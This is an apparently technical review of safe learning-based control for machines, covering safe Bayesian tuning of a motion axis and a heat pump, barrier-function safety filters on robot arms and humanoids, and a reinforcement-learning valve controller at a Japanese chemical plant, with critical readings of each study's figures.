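| 35 | 4.0 | 12.9 | 5.7 | 13.3 |

The second trial allows a gain of 27. A gain of 35 remains forbidden, although its estimate of 5.7 is far below the limit, because the model has almost no information about it.

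An algorithm that explored the whole safe region in this way would waste trials on gains that perform poorly. GoOSE, the algorithm that König and colleagues adapted, first picks the most promising setting among those that might be safe. If the pessimistic estimate for that setting is within the limits, the axis tries it. Otherwise the axis tries settings at the edge of the known safe region, starting with those nearest the chosen setting, until the model either classifies the chosen setting as safe or rules it out.

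### What the caution cost

In ten simulated tuning runs, GoOSE needed a median of 35.5 trials and broke no limit. Constrained Bayesian optimisation, which discourages unsafe trials without forbidding them, needed 18 trials and broke the limits in 28% of them. Both did as well as the best of 550 settings on a grid.

On the real axis, König and colleagues changed a feed-forward gain, a controller setting that GoOSE did not tune, every 50 trials. The search had not finished after the first 50 trials, but it needed only 16 after the last change because data from earlier conditions helped. They also wrapped elastic bands around the axis to increase its friction, and GoOSE recovered nearly the original accuracy in ten trials. The axis stayed within its limits in both tests.

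The GoOSE experiments did not include a comparison with a standard tuning procedure. In *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020) compared the constrained method with relay feedback tuning, which makes an axis oscillate on purpose and calculates gains from the oscillation. The constrained method performed better in simulations of an axis of a computer-controlled grinding machine, and they also used it on the real machine.

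The constrained method multiplies the expected gain from a trial by the probability that the trial stays within the limit. In the example above, a setting with an estimate of 9 units and a standard deviation of 1 has an 84% chance of staying below 10. The method can still try this setting if the expected improvement is large enough, whereas GoOSE would reject it because 9 + 3 × 1 = 12, which is above the limit. For the real grinding machine, Khosravi and colleagues added an automatic search for the gains at which the axis becomes unstable, and a penalty for settings close to those gains.

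### When the error bars are wrong

GoOSE guarantees safety only with high probability, and only if the limits vary as smoothly as the model assumes. If the engineer in the example had chosen a length scale of 30 instead of 10, the model's error bars would have been too narrow, and GoOSE would have treated every gain up to 38 as safe after the first trial. An axis that starts to resonate at a gain of 30 could then have gone straight from running calmly to shaking violently. GoOSE does not check individual commands during a trial, so the drive's own protection would have to stop the movement.

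A change in the machine can also make old data misleading. In one simulation, König and colleagues doubled the axis's moment of inertia for 100 trials and then restored it. The heavier axis vibrated less, so high gains were safe for it. Without information about the load, GoOSE kept using those gains after the load was removed, and the axis violated both limits several times. With an extra model input that reflected the load, which the team estimated from noise in the speed signal, the axis stayed within both limits.

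The team therefore has to know in advance which changes matter and be able to measure them. A worn bearing that nobody thought to include would have the same effect as the unknown load. On the real axis, some trials also broke a limit when the model left out the feed-forward change.

König, Krishnadas and colleagues (2024) say in *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* that even one bad trial is unacceptable when retuning a machine during production. They tested a faster version of GoOSE on a real nanometre-precision stage for the semiconductor industry, with different payloads and step sizes. The algorithm searches for better gains, then stops until conditions change enough to restart the search. It drops the oldest data when its memory is full.

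In this version, the initial safe gains are also the fallback controller. The stage returns to them if a sudden change leaves the model unable to identify any safe setting. They must be safe for every load and every movement. If the engineer misjudges them for one load, both the first trial and the fallback are unsafe with that load.

### A heat pump that takes smaller steps near its pressure limit

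In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (2025), Garg, Silvas and Willems applied a similar idea to the heat pump that cools the cabin of a battery-electric vehicle. Garg works for the truck maker DAF, but nothing in the paper identifies the vehicle as a truck. They tested the method in simulation and on a real vehicle on rollers in a climate chamber, but the method did not learn on the road.

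The policy sets only the subcooling target, which is how far the liquid refrigerant should cool below its boiling point before it reaches the expansion valve. Ordinary feedback loops then move the valve and set the compressor's speed. More subcooling raises the heat pump's efficiency up to a point, but it also raises the pressure after the compressor, which must stay below 21 bar. The reward is the efficiency minus the error in the cooled air's temperature.

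Each experiment tests one setting and takes about five minutes. The system settles, and the controller then averages the reward over a minute. A Gaussian process estimates the reward for all settings, and the policy tries the setting whose reward is most uncertain among those that could still be the best.

Unlike GoOSE, this method has no error bars for the limit. It starts from a target known to be safe, 15 °C in the simulation, and tries targets 0.5 °C above and below it to find which direction raises the pressure. The size of any step beyond the highest target tried so far is 30 divided by the value of a barrier function, which grows as the pressure approaches the limit. The search stops when the barrier value reaches 170, which corresponds to 1 bar below the limit, so the last steps are about 0.2 °C.

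Garg and colleagues compared the method in simulation with random exploration and with a search that always tries the most uncertain setting:

| Method | Experiments | Time | Kept the pressure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | 18 | 1.5 h | Yes |
| Most uncertain setting first | 22 | 1.8 h | No |
| Random | 25 | 2.1 h | No |

Safe exploration therefore took 18% to 28% less time than unsafe exploration, the opposite of the result for the rotary axis. The comparison favours the safe method, though, because the other two searched all targets from 3 to 40 °C, and no target above 25 °C keeps the pressure limit. They spent some of their time on experiments that a simple upper bound would have ruled out. The safe method lost only 0.1% of the reward, because it stopped at 23.7 °C, close to the best target of 24 °C.

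On the vehicle, Garg and colleagues ran two tests at 35 °C, with pressure limits of 21 and 19 bar. In the first, the method tried eight settings, which would take about 40 minutes at five minutes each, and chose a target of 15.3 °C. In the second, it chose 14.8 °C. The best target was 14.4 °C, and both choices came within 2% of the best reward.

These tests provide little evidence about the safety mechanism because the best target was far from the limit. The highest target the method tried in the first test was 18.7 °C. The paper reports that pressure reaches 21 bar at a target of 21.2 °C and 19 bar at 25.3 °C. These two temperatures are probably swapped, since the stricter 19 bar limit should be reached at the lower target, but either way the highest target tried was at least 2.5 °C below the limit.

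The method needs no model of the heat pump, but the operator must know a safe starting target, the lowest sensible target and the pressure limit. The existing feedback loops must be stable, the weather and the cooling demand must stay constant during the search, and the pressure must rise steadily in one direction.

If the pressure also rose at low targets, the method would risk unsafe pressures, because it limits its step size only on the side that the first three experiments identified as dangerous. On the other side, it can jump directly to any target that looks promising. A change in the weather during the search would also make the earlier pressure readings misleading, as the unknown load did for GoOSE.

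The barrier value that sets the next step is a one-minute average taken after the system has settled, so a short pressure peak on the way to a new target does not affect it. Protecting the compressor from such a peak would need a pressure cut-out that works independently of the learning.

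## A robot arm and a walking humanoid: filtering every command

The heat pump's controller could wait for the pressure to settle before choosing its next step, but a robot joint can reach its end stop in a tenth of a second, so a supervisor has to check every command. It also has to consider all the joints together, because accelerating one pushes on the others. The usual tool is a safety filter built from control barrier functions (CBFs). In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) put such a filter between a learned policy and the motors of an arm and a humanoid, and counted how often each robot exceeded its limits.

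### From a distance to a limit on acceleration

A control barrier function h is non-negative inside the safe set and zero at its edge. With h′ for its rate of change, the filter enforces

h′ ≥ −λh

This lets h decrease at a rate at most proportional to its current value, so in the worst case h decays exponentially and never crosses zero. The constant λ sets the maximum decay rate.

For a speed limit, h is the margin v_max − v, which shrinks at a rate equal to the acceleration a, so the condition becomes a ≤ λ(v_max − v). With λ = 20 per second and a limit of 2 rad/s, a joint moving at 1.9 rad/s may accelerate at no more than 2 rad/s².

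A position limit takes one more step. If d is the distance left, then d′ = −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the condition says nothing about the command. The remedy is to apply it twice, each time with λ/2. The first application gives a speed limit that shrinks with distance:

v ≤ (λ/2)·d

The second treats the margin (λ/2)d − v as a new barrier function and limits how fast that may shrink. Working this through gives

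a ≤ −λv + (λ²/4)·d

With λ = 20 per second and 0.1 rad (about 6°) left, the second term is 10 rad/s². A joint moving towards the limit at 0.25 rad/s may accelerate at up to 5 rad/s². At 0.5 rad/s it may not accelerate, and at 1 rad/s it must brake at 10 rad/s² or more. If it brakes at exactly 10 rad/s² and then keeps braking only as hard as the rule requires, after a tenth of a second it has 0.037 rad left and is moving at 0.37 rad/s, and it continues to approach the limit without reaching it.

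The guarantee holds only if the joint starts within the speed limit, which is 1 rad/s at this distance. At 1.5 rad/s, the rule starts braking at 20 rad/s² but eases off too early, and the joint slides 0.0025 rad past its position limit. Steady braking at 11.25 rad/s² would have stopped it in time. A filter has to run from the start of a movement because it may not be able to stop a joint in time if the joint is already moving too fast.

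A larger λ lets the joint move faster near its limit but demands more of the motor. With λ = 40, the joint may do 2 rad/s at 0.1 rad, and it then has to brake at 40 rad/s². (Muraccioli and colleagues also divide the distance term by a factor of at least 1 for extra caution.)

The same formula prevents a robot from hitting itself when d is the distance between two body parts minus a safety margin. That distance depends on several joints, so the formula gives one inequality that their accelerations must satisfy together.

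### Which command is nearest

The policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and the gains Kp and Kd turn it into a torque. From the robot's masses and current motion, the filter can calculate the acceleration this torque would cause. It then solves a quadratic program (QP) in every cycle:

minimise the squared distance from the policy's command, subject to the limits on position, speed, torque and collision

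All of these limits are linear in the accelerations, which makes the problem quick to solve.

For a single joint, the nearest admissible command is the limit. With several joints, it depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the policy wants to accelerate two joints at 5 rad/s² each, and a collision limit requires the two accelerations to add up to at most 6. The nearest pair of accelerations is 3 and 3. But if the first joint moves twice the inertia of the second, the pair with the nearest torques is 4.2 and 1.8, which reduces the lighter joint's acceleration more.

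Muraccioli and colleagues tested both versions of the filter, one that minimises the change in torque and one that minimises the change in acceleration. The acceleration version's objective converts the policy's torques into accelerations by inverting the robot's inertia matrix, so an error in the model also distorts the filter's target.

### An arm outside its training conditions

The arm was a Kinova Gen3 with seven joints. It used a published policy that someone else had trained to reach targets, with no safety constraints. The policy ran at 100 Hz and the filter at 1 kHz, so the filter recalculated the torques ten times for each policy output.

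The team first tested whether the filter interferes with normal operation. The arm moved back and forth between two targets 200 mm apart for ten cycles. With the filter, its path differed from the policy's average unfiltered path by about as much as the unfiltered repetitions differed from one another, and a statistical test bounded the extra deviation at 0.5 mm.

In the next test, the arm started from the manufacturer's default pose instead of the pose used in training. Without a filter, the policy drove joint 4 past its limit, and the arm's built-in protection shut it down. Both versions of the filter kept the joint within its limit. Engineers want a filter for situations like this, where the policy is competent at its task and fails only because the starting pose has changed.

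### Ten violations a second on a humanoid

The Unitree H1 is harder to filter than the arm because it has 19 joints, its feet strike the ground, and it can fall over. The team's walking policy controlled only the legs and ran at 40 Hz, while the filter ran at 400 Hz. The team had trained the policy to respect position and torque limits and to keep the robot's ankles apart. The filter enforced the same constraints and added others on joint speed and on collisions between other body parts.

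They ran the robot for about a minute in each mode, with a commanded walking speed of zero, at which the policy drifts about rather than standing still. These are the violations per second on the real robot, added up over all joints:

| Limit | Bare policy | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
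| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The headline 92% reduction is real but overstates the filter's benefit, because almost all of it comes from torque. The filter sets torque directly, so a plain clamp on each motor's torque would presumably have removed those violations too. The position figure of 0.02 violations a second is about one a minute, too few to show much. For joint speed, the torque version cut violations by a quarter, from roughly 63 to 48 in a one-minute run, while the acceleration version raised them by a quarter, to roughly 79. With a single run per mode, some of the difference may be chance.

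Even the better result, 0.80 a second, would add up to 2,880 violations an hour. In simulation, both versions had none at all.

### An inaccurate model and what the observer can correct

The filter predicts accelerations from a model of the robot, but the mass in the official H1 model was off by more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight. The team added known masses until the simulated and real joints followed their targets similarly, and they describe the result as closer but not perfect.

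A disturbance observer corrects for part of the remaining model error. It uses the model and the motor torques to predict how the robot's momentum should change, then compares this with the measured change. The difference comes from effects missing from the model, such as ground forces, friction or extra mass, and the observer converts it into an extra torque on each joint. The filter includes this torque in its next calculation.

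The observer smooths its estimate to suppress noise, so the estimate lags. It catches up with the steady pull of a missing mass on the joints, but a foot strike can be over before the estimate has risen much. Muraccioli and colleagues think this lag probably contributes to the remaining speed violations.

The observer's estimate also depends on the speed of the robot's body, which nothing on the H1 measures directly. The team infers the speed from the motion sensor and the assumption that a foot on the ground does not slip. The feet have no force sensors either, so the team uses the observer's own estimate of knee torque to determine which foot carries the weight. The speed and torque estimates therefore depend on each other, and a slipping foot would corrupt both.

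Some error always remains, and the paper proves a bound on what it can do. If the real acceleration never differs from the intended one by more than δ, then a joint that starts at its speed limit can exceed the limit after a time t by at most

(δ/λ)·(1 − e^(−λt))

With λ = 20 and δ = 10 rad/s², velocity can exceed its limit by at most 0.5 rad/s. For a position limit, the bound is 4δ/λ², or 0.1 rad. Engineers can therefore move the limits inwards by these amounts. But an error of 100 rad/s² during a 10 ms foot strike could add 0.9 rad/s, and the bounds help only if engineers know δ in advance. A larger λ reduces both bounds but requires harder braking.

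Errors in the model also explain why the acceleration version did worse. On the real robot, it changed the policy's torques by an average of 12.4 newton-metres, compared with 2.6 for the torque version, yet stayed only 0.9% closer to the policy's accelerations than that version did. In simulation, where the model is correct, it stayed 14% closer. The torque version therefore seems the better choice for any robot whose model is uncertain.

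*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds tolerance for disturbances into the barrier condition. In simulations with a deliberately wrong model and no filter, the left hand sank more than 5 cm into the torso and the feet overlapped by more than 3 cm. The filter prevented both collisions. The simulations had none of the real foot strikes or sensor delays that caused the trouble on the H1.

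### When no command satisfies every limit

The rule for a position limit works only if the motor can brake as hard as the rule requires. In the first example, the rule requires the joint to brake at 10 rad/s². If the joint can brake at only 8 rad/s², no command satisfies both the rule and the torque limit, so the QP is infeasible, meaning it has no solution. The proof then no longer applies, but the robot still needs a command within 2.5 ms.

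Infeasibility occurred when the team simulated the H1 on terrain made of randomly tilted boxes, but not on flat ground. On the boxes, a foot can land at an angle that pushes several joints towards their limits at once. The paper gives infeasibility rates of about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version, but does not specify what these are percentages of.

The team tried two responses to the QP having no solution. With damping, the motors only resist movement until the QP has a solution again. This is sensible for an arm, but a humanoid will sink to the ground if it lasts. With rollback, the policy regains control, limited only by a clamp on its torques. Unlike a typical fallback controller, rollback relies on the policy exactly when the limits conflict. Rollback did marginally better, and only rollback had runs that lasted the full 60 seconds, but the differences were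 too small to be statistically significant.

Another solution is to let the QP break a limit but penalize it heavily for doing so, as Schenke's motor supervisor does when noise rules out every voltage. The filter then strongly favors staying within the limits but no longer guarantees it. Muraccioli and colleagues suggest ranking the limits in future work, so that the filter would break a torque or speed limit before a position or collision limit. That ranking seems right for short violations, because a motor usually survives a few milliseconds of extra torque, while a joint driven into its end stop may not.

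### Fewer violations, more falls

None of the filter's limits concerns balance. To test how this affects walking, the team ran 200 simulated trials of each controller, using the same set of random starting conditions for every controller. A trial ended when the robot fell, exceeded a limit by a set amount (1° for a joint position, for example) or reached 60 seconds.

With an aggressive speed command on flat ground, every trial of the unfiltered policy ended in a violation, 84% at a joint limit and 16% in a self-collision, and the median trial lasted 2.59 s. With the filter, every trial ended in a fall rather than a violation, after a median of 2.96 s (acceleration version) or 3.10 s (torque version).

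The extra half second comes largely from how the trials were scored. When the team let the unfiltered policy continue after violations and ended trials only at falls, it stayed up about as long as the filtered one, so the filter had little effect on when the robot fell.

On the tilted boxes, the filter did not improve median survival, which was 10 to 11 s for every controller. Without the filter, 79% of trials ended at a joint limit, while 42% to 53% of filtered trials ended in falls. Few if any of the remaining filtered trials lasted the full 60 seconds, so most of them presumably still ended with a violated limit.

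Muraccioli and colleagues describe the change as one from unsafe violations to "physically admissible failures". This is a fair description as far as the hardware is concerned, because excessive torque can ruin a gearbox. For a person standing beside the robot, however, a fall is probably worse than a ruined gearbox, and stopping a humanoid without a fall is itself a hard problem.

*Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) uses a barrier function to maintain balance by keeping the robot's centre of mass above the area spanned by its feet. This works for leaning and reaching. In ordinary walking, however, the centre of mass repeatedly leaves that area, so a filter that strictly enforced the limit would prevent the robot from walking normally.

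Morton and colleagues also show why a filter that looks only one step ahead cannot handle every obstacle. When a simulated humanoid walks towards a bar at head height, it can avoid the bar by crouching or by bending backwards. Both options satisfy the barrier condition at every step, but bending backwards makes the robot fall over. In their experiments, a human operator has to choose between the two.

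### Filtering on both sides of the policy

Many humanoid policies take a human movement as input, from a recording or a live operator, and make the robot copy it. A filter can then correct the movement before the policy receives it, the command after the policy has issued it, or both. Morton and colleagues compared these options in simulation on a Unitree G1, in 100 trials each. In one test the operator's arms crossed, and in the other the robot's hand chopped down towards a table. These are the results with a policy called TWIST2:

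| Filter | Frames with self-collision | Deepest overlap | Frames with hand in table | Deepest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 97 mm | 20.6% | 424 mm |
| Input only | 8.5% | 12 mm | 12.6% | 100 mm |
| Output only | 0.35% | 0.5 mm | 0.28% | 0.09 mm |
| Both | 0.02% | 0.03 mm | 0.05% | 0.02 mm |

Filtering the input helps least because the policy overshoots even a safe movement. The output filter acts just before the motors, so nothing can undo its correction. On the real G1, though, the output filter alone let the hand dip slightly below the limit during fast chops, which Morton and colleagues attribute to small errors in the model. With both filters, the hand stayed above the limit. The input filter depends only on the robot's geometry, which engineers know far better than its masses and friction.

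### Making violations expensive in training

In the first row of the table, a well-trained policy let the robot's arms and torso collide in more than a third of all frames, even though these parts do not change after training. The H1's policy was trained with a torque limit but still exceeded it 3.14 times a second in simulation and 8.97 times a second on the robot.

That training used constraints as terminations (CaT), a method which Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) introduced in *CaT* for a small four-legged robot. Leziart is also an author of the filter study, so the comparison does not come from a rival camp. CaT avoids weighing a penalty against the reward. Instead, a violation puts the future reward at risk. In each step, training calculates for every constraint

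δ = p × (size of the violation) / (largest recent violation)

and multiplies all the reward from then on by 1 − δ, using the largest δ of any constraint. If a motor exceeds its limit by 0.5 newton-metres, the largest recent excess was 2 and p is 0.25, then δ is 0.0625 and the policy loses 6% of its future reward. If it does this for 20 steps in a row, it loses 72%.

Unlike a fixed penalty, the loss is a fraction of the reward, so it scales with the reward. But a violation can still produce a net gain. In this example, that happens when the violation raises all later reward by more than about 7%.

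Setting p to 1, so that the worst violations cancel all later reward, would prevent most trades of constraint violations for reward. When Chane-Sane and colleagues did this for every constraint, the robot learned nothing, which they attribute to overly strict enforcement that hindered exploration. They kept p = 1 for collisions and foot forces, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other constraints, including torque.

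On the real robot, the policy climbed stairs, a slope and a platform as high as the robot's body. The robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version that also treated the commanded walking speed as a constraint succeeded in 91% of attempts, up from 79%, but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. Both violation rates are small for a method that adds a few lines to the training code and needs no computation on the robot. However, they are averages over the test conditions, and nothing on the robot prevents further violations.

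### Giving the policy only safe options

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) instead changes what the policy's outputs mean, so that no output can be unsafe. For each limit, the method adds a variable μ equal to the distance left before the limit, which turns "position ≤ maximum" into "position + μ = maximum". The states that satisfy all these equations form a surface called the constraint manifold. Each policy output is a direction along this surface, so the robot cannot leave it.

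With one joint and one limit, this amounts to scaling the speed command. In the simplest version the factor is

βμ / √(1 + (βμ)²)

With β = 10, the joint gets 99.5% of the commanded speed at 1 rad from the limit, 71% at 0.1 rad, 10% at 0.01 rad and nothing at the limit itself. A barrier filter cuts back only the commands that break its condition. The manifold changes every command, slightly when the joint is far from the limit and more as it gets closer, so different outputs produce different motions. This avoids the flat region where, as Markgraf and colleagues showed for projection, the policy has nothing to learn from. The disadvantage is that in this simple case the joint also slows down when it moves away from the limit.

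Liu and colleagues compared their method with a barrier filter on a simulated quadrotor and found theirs safer and less sensitive to disturbances. They explain that the filter's quadratic program (QP) modifies a command only after a violation. This is true of violations of the barrier condition, but that condition restricts commands well before the quadrotor reaches the wall, so part of the difference may come from how they designed the condition.

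Their strongest evidence is a test in which a KUKA arm learned to play air hockey on a real table. A policy trained in simulation scored on 87% of its shots in simulation but only 12% on the real table, where uneven air made the puck drift. After 3,000 more shots over about 24 hours on the real table, it scored on 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner. The largest constraint violation in the regular evaluations stayed close to zero. A policy trained with CaT alone could not safely learn on the real table, because it stays within its limits only after it has learned them.

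The method shares the filter's weaknesses. It needs a model, and in a simulated version of the game, violations became more frequent when the model overestimated how fast the joints could move. The method also failed in about a tenth of simulated runs with ten obstacles moving as fast as the robot, and Liu and colleagues found cases in which no action could have avoided a collision.

Kumar and Prakash (2025) restrict the options further in *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy varies an arm's stiffness and damping during a movement, which can make the arm unstable. For example, a spring of 200 N/m stretched by 0.1 m stores 1 joule. If the controller raises the stiffness to 800 N/m while the spring is stretched, the stored energy rises to 4 joules, and the arm turns the extra 3 joules into motion. If this happens repeatedly, the arm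 swings more and more widely.

A known theorem says how fast stiffness may change. For one direction of movement, with K for stiffness, D for damping, H for the effective mass and α for a constant, the arm is stable if

D ≥ αH and K′ ≤ 2αK − αD′

With α = 0.05 per second, as in the paper, and constant damping, a stiffness of 200 N/m may rise by at most about 21 N/m in the first second. Kumar and Prakash generate schedules by drawing random numbers, squaring them, and using the squares as the margins by which the two stability conditions hold. Since a square is never negative, every schedule they generate is stable, and training needs no penalty or filter. A further step shrinks these margins whenever the torques would exceed the motors' limits.

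With the conditions switched off for the second half of a movement, the training score kept improving while the stiffness grew and the arm began to oscillate, so a good score did not show that the arm was stable. On a real Franka arm with its torque limits halved in software, the torque step kept all five test movements within the limits, and three of the five exceeded them without it.

The certificate covers movement in free space but not contact, and contact is the main reason to vary stiffness. It also guarantees only that the arm will follow its path, and a stable arm will follow a path that leads into an obstacle. In the test with an obstacle, the arm went around it because the researchers had specified a point for it to pass through.

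### The case for doing both

A filter on the robot works with any policy, including one downloaded from the internet, and engineers can change its limits after training. But it needs a model of the robot and accurate measurements, it looks only one step ahead, and sometimes no command satisfies all its limits. Training the policy itself to be safe can account for more than the next step, adds no computation at run time and can teach the policy to cope with noisy sensors, but it cannot rule out any particular violation.

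Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured how the two work together. They trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal among obstacles, with a barrier filter acting during training, with a reward that penalised commands the filter had to correct, with both or with neither. Then they tested the policies in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
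|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained behind a filter without the extra reward came to depend on the filter, and did worse than a policy with no safety training once the filter was removed. Adding the reward fixed this, but the filter still added six points to the best policy. The filter is therefore worth keeping on where possible, and the reward helps when the filter fails or has no solution.

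The same group then ran a G1 without a filter because they considered the robot's estimates of its own position too noisy for one. The robot avoided obstacles even when the operator steered it towards them. It also climbed 0.3 m steps, where a policy without this training stumbled.

How much a policy can learn from a safety barrier during training depends on what it can sense. In *PAC-MAN*, Yang, Li and Ames (2026) trained a G1 to dodge balls using a depth camera in its head. A detailed barrier covering every joint gave the best results when the policy knew exactly where the ball was. When the policy had only the camera's view, training with that barrier gave worse results than training with a simpler one. Adding a filter that received the ball's true position recovered the lost performance, but only a simulator can supply that position. The real robot ran a policy trained with the simpler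 barrier, without a filter, and succeeded on 95% of throws.

This suggests using a filter that checks every command to enforce joint-angle and torque limits, since encoders measure joint angles precisely and torque limits don't depend on the surroundings. A camera may lose sight of a ball or a person's hand, so constraints involving their positions have to depend more on the policy's training. Muraccioli and colleagues leave open when to add the filter to training. They expect that adding it at the start would restrict exploration too much, and that after CaT has removed most violations, the policy might have little left to learn from it.

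## A chemical plant: learned valve control inside an existing control system

The liquid in a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, changes so slowly that operators used to adjust the column's two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. A learned controller now sets these valves. The slow pace leaves enough time for people to supervise it and for alarms and a separate shutdown system to respond, whereas a humanoid's filter has 2.5 ms to find a safe command.

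The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, which makes the plant's control system, supplied the learned controller. In a joint press release, Yokogawa (2022) and JSR announced that the controller had run the column for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. A year later, Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials announced the controller's permanent adoption.

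### Two valves on a butadiene column

The distillation column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Heat at the bottom of the column boils off the lighter substances, and the heavier ones collect there as a liquid. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so small disturbances can spoil the product. The column runs partly on waste heat, which costs almost nothing, and partly on steam.

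The operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. These goals conflict because extra heat boils off liquid and lowers the level. Rain or snow can also change the column's temperature suddenly. Plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* had tried to automate the two valves with PID loops and with advanced process control (APC), which uses a model of the process to set the targets of PID loops. Neither worked, so the learned controller replaced manual control.

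Yokogawa distinguishes three ways in which AI can act on a plant. It can suggest targets to an operator, enter targets into existing PID loops, or set the valve openings itself. A person can reject a bad suggestion, and a PID loop with a slightly wrong target still holds the process steady. The Yokkaichi controller sets the valve openings directly, so no loop beneath it corrects the liquid level.

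### Learning in small steps

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), in 2018 and first tested it on a simulated vinyl acetate plant. Dynamic policy programming is a form of RL that penalises large changes to the policy. In each update, the new probability of a command is proportional to

old probability × e^(η·A)

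where A is the command's estimated advantage over the average command and η sets how fast the policy may change. Suppose two valve settings are equally likely, and η times the difference in their advantages is 0.5. Their probabilities become 62% and 38%. An algorithm that always picked the apparent winner would jump to 100%, even if the estimate came from a few unlucky samples.

"Kernel" means that the algorithm estimates the value of a new situation by comparing it with similar ones in its data. "Factorial" means that it chooses each valve's command separately. Ten valves with five positions each have 9.8 million combinations, but rating each valve's positions separately leaves only 50 options. With two valves the saving is small, 10 options instead of 25, so the method matters more for plants with more valves.

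The algorithm needs only about 30 learning trials, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), an interview with Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan. He says that training penalizes the controller for moving away from the desired outcome. These penalties are part of the reward, so they don't guarantee that the process will stay within any limit.

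The trials ran on a plant simulator, which was based on the plant's design information, according to the 2022 press release. For newer projects, Yokogawa can use deep learning to generate a simulator from two years of plant records, according to PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025). This is quicker than modelling the physics, but the simulator may be wrong about valve movements that the operators never tried, a weakness it shares with the rock-breaker model fitted to an operator's recordings.

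### Eighteen months before the controller touched a valve

The project began in August 2020. After training, engineers ran the controller on past operating data to see whether its commands were stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. Because the data showed only how the column responded to the operators' commands, the engineers could judge whether one of the controller's commands looked sensible, but not how the column would have responded to a series of them.

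They then ran the controller on live data and asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its commands. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials described this stage at a 2026 Yokogawa conference, as reported in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. For six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and, if they accepted it, typed it into the control system. If they kept to their usual 15-minute interval, they reviewed about 17,500 recommendations. When the controller's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the team retrained it.

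This was the most informative test, since the real column responded to real commands. But until the controller took over, the operators acted as a safety filter and could refuse a command before it reached the valves, so the six months tested the controller and the operators together.

The operators were nervous at first. During the 35 days, operators phoned one of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they would not have thought of. According to Sakura, nobody had to take over.

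Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that the companies also checked the controller against the Japanese government's guidelines for AI reliability. JSR's Masataka Masutani and Yokogawa's Keiichiro Kobuchi, who started the project together, had both sat on a committee that wrote guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety. They knew the subject well, but the check was not independent because they had helped write the rules and wanted the project to succeed.

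### What the companies report

According to the companies, the column made no product outside its specification during the 35 days. Over the following year, the controller kept working despite a difference of about 40 °C between winter and summer, and it used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than operators had used under manual control. The 40% does not refer to the steam consumption of the whole plant. The companies don't say how they allowed for differences in weather or production between the two periods, and Gopalakrishnan says the customer did the calculation.

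The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff hope to reach 2%. According to Sakura, by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. That is much longer than the record of any robot or suspension in the research literature, but it is too short to show that serious failures are very rare. If failures happened at random 0.75 times a year on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in four years.

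The record may also cover more than one controller. The 2023 press release says the model was robust because it could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's account says that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown that followed the 35 days. Unless the two accounts refer to different shutdowns, they contradict each other, and the robustness claim loses most of its support.

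All of these figures come from the two companies, not from independent measurements. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of Sakura's talk. The operators' experience is probably the most reliable evidence, since the plant has kept using the controller and has reason to stop if it causes trouble.

### The layers around the controller

A process plant has several layers of protection, each there in case the one below it fails. In the lowest, basic control, a distributed control system (DCS) reads the sensors, runs the PID loops and moves the valves. At Yokkaichi the DCS is Yokogawa's CENTUM VP. If a measurement drifts too far, the DCS raises an alarm and an operator has to act. The next layer is a safety instrumented system, which normally has its own sensors, logic and valves, and shuts the process down at a fixed threshold. Relief valves open mechanically when the pressure is too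 high, so they need no computer.

Interlocks are fixed rules that block an action or force one. Yokogawa gives the example of a rule that prevents equipment from starting until certain conditions hold. Another interlock might cut the steam if the liquid level falls too low. Some interlocks run in the DCS, but those that guard against serious accidents usually run in the separate safety system.

The learned controller operates at the lowest layer. During the 35-day test, it exchanged data with the DCS over OPC, an industry standard for connecting control software, and the DCS moved the valves. Rule-based limits restricted the learned controller's commands, and all existing alarms, interlocks and safety systems stayed active.

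This placement limits the harm the controller can do, because it can only output two valve openings and can't raise an alarm threshold or hold a shutdown valve open. Its worst command is one that an operator could have typed by mistake, and the designers of a safety system have to consider valves in the wrong position anyway. But they may not have considered a controller that keeps moving both valves the wrong way together.

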